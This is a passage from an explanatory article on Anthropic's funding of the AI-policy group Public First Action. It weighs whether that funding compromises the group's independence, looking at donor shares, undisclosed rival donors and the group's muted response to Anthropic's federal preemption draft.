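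This arithmetic leaves out a firm motivated by both safety and profit, which is the most likely description of Anthropic. Such a firm would also donate, so we can't tell from the donation whether a firm has both motives or only one. Its mixed motives would show mainly when safety and profit required different rules.

### Whether Public First Action is independent

A group that campaigns for AI rules has an obvious conflict of interest when an AI company pays much of its budget. Anthropic may have supplied up to 40% of Public First Action's income. Citation Needed notes that some critics think the company is simply promoting policies that help its business.

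The group would survive losing Anthropic as a donor, but it would be smaller. Its other donors had given enough to cover everything it sent to its super PACs by the end of September, but without Anthropic's money it would have had far less left for education and lobbying.

A donor on that scale can influence a group without giving orders. Staff who hope for a third gift may avoid a subject that would annoy the company, and outsiders would never hear about it. For instance, Public First Action's stated priorities don't include data centres. The group could be deferring to a donor, or it could care more about dangerous models than about land and electricity.

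Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, told CNBC that the group has donors at rival companies. This is a fair answer if those gifts are large, but the group doesn't publish them. The disclosed donations are less reassuring, since people at Anthropic gave nearly all the money that Public First PAC raised in the second quarter of 2026.

Open disagreement with Anthropic would be better evidence of independence, but so far it has been mild or indirect. Carson would accept federal preemption on looser terms than those in Anthropic's framework. The other examples come from people and groups close to Public First Action. Its super PACs spent about $13 million supporting Bores, who criticized Anthropic's leaked draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson also leads, had already objected to the preemption language in the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim found that Anthropic's draft handled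 preemption in much the same way.

Public First Action does not appear to have criticised the draft publicly. It may have objected in private, or been too busy with an election less than three weeks away. Still, its stated priority is to preserve states' authority over AI, and Anthropic, its largest known donor, had just proposed to limit that authority. Anthropic has promised a revised text, which will give the group another chance to say whether the federal safeguards are strong enough.
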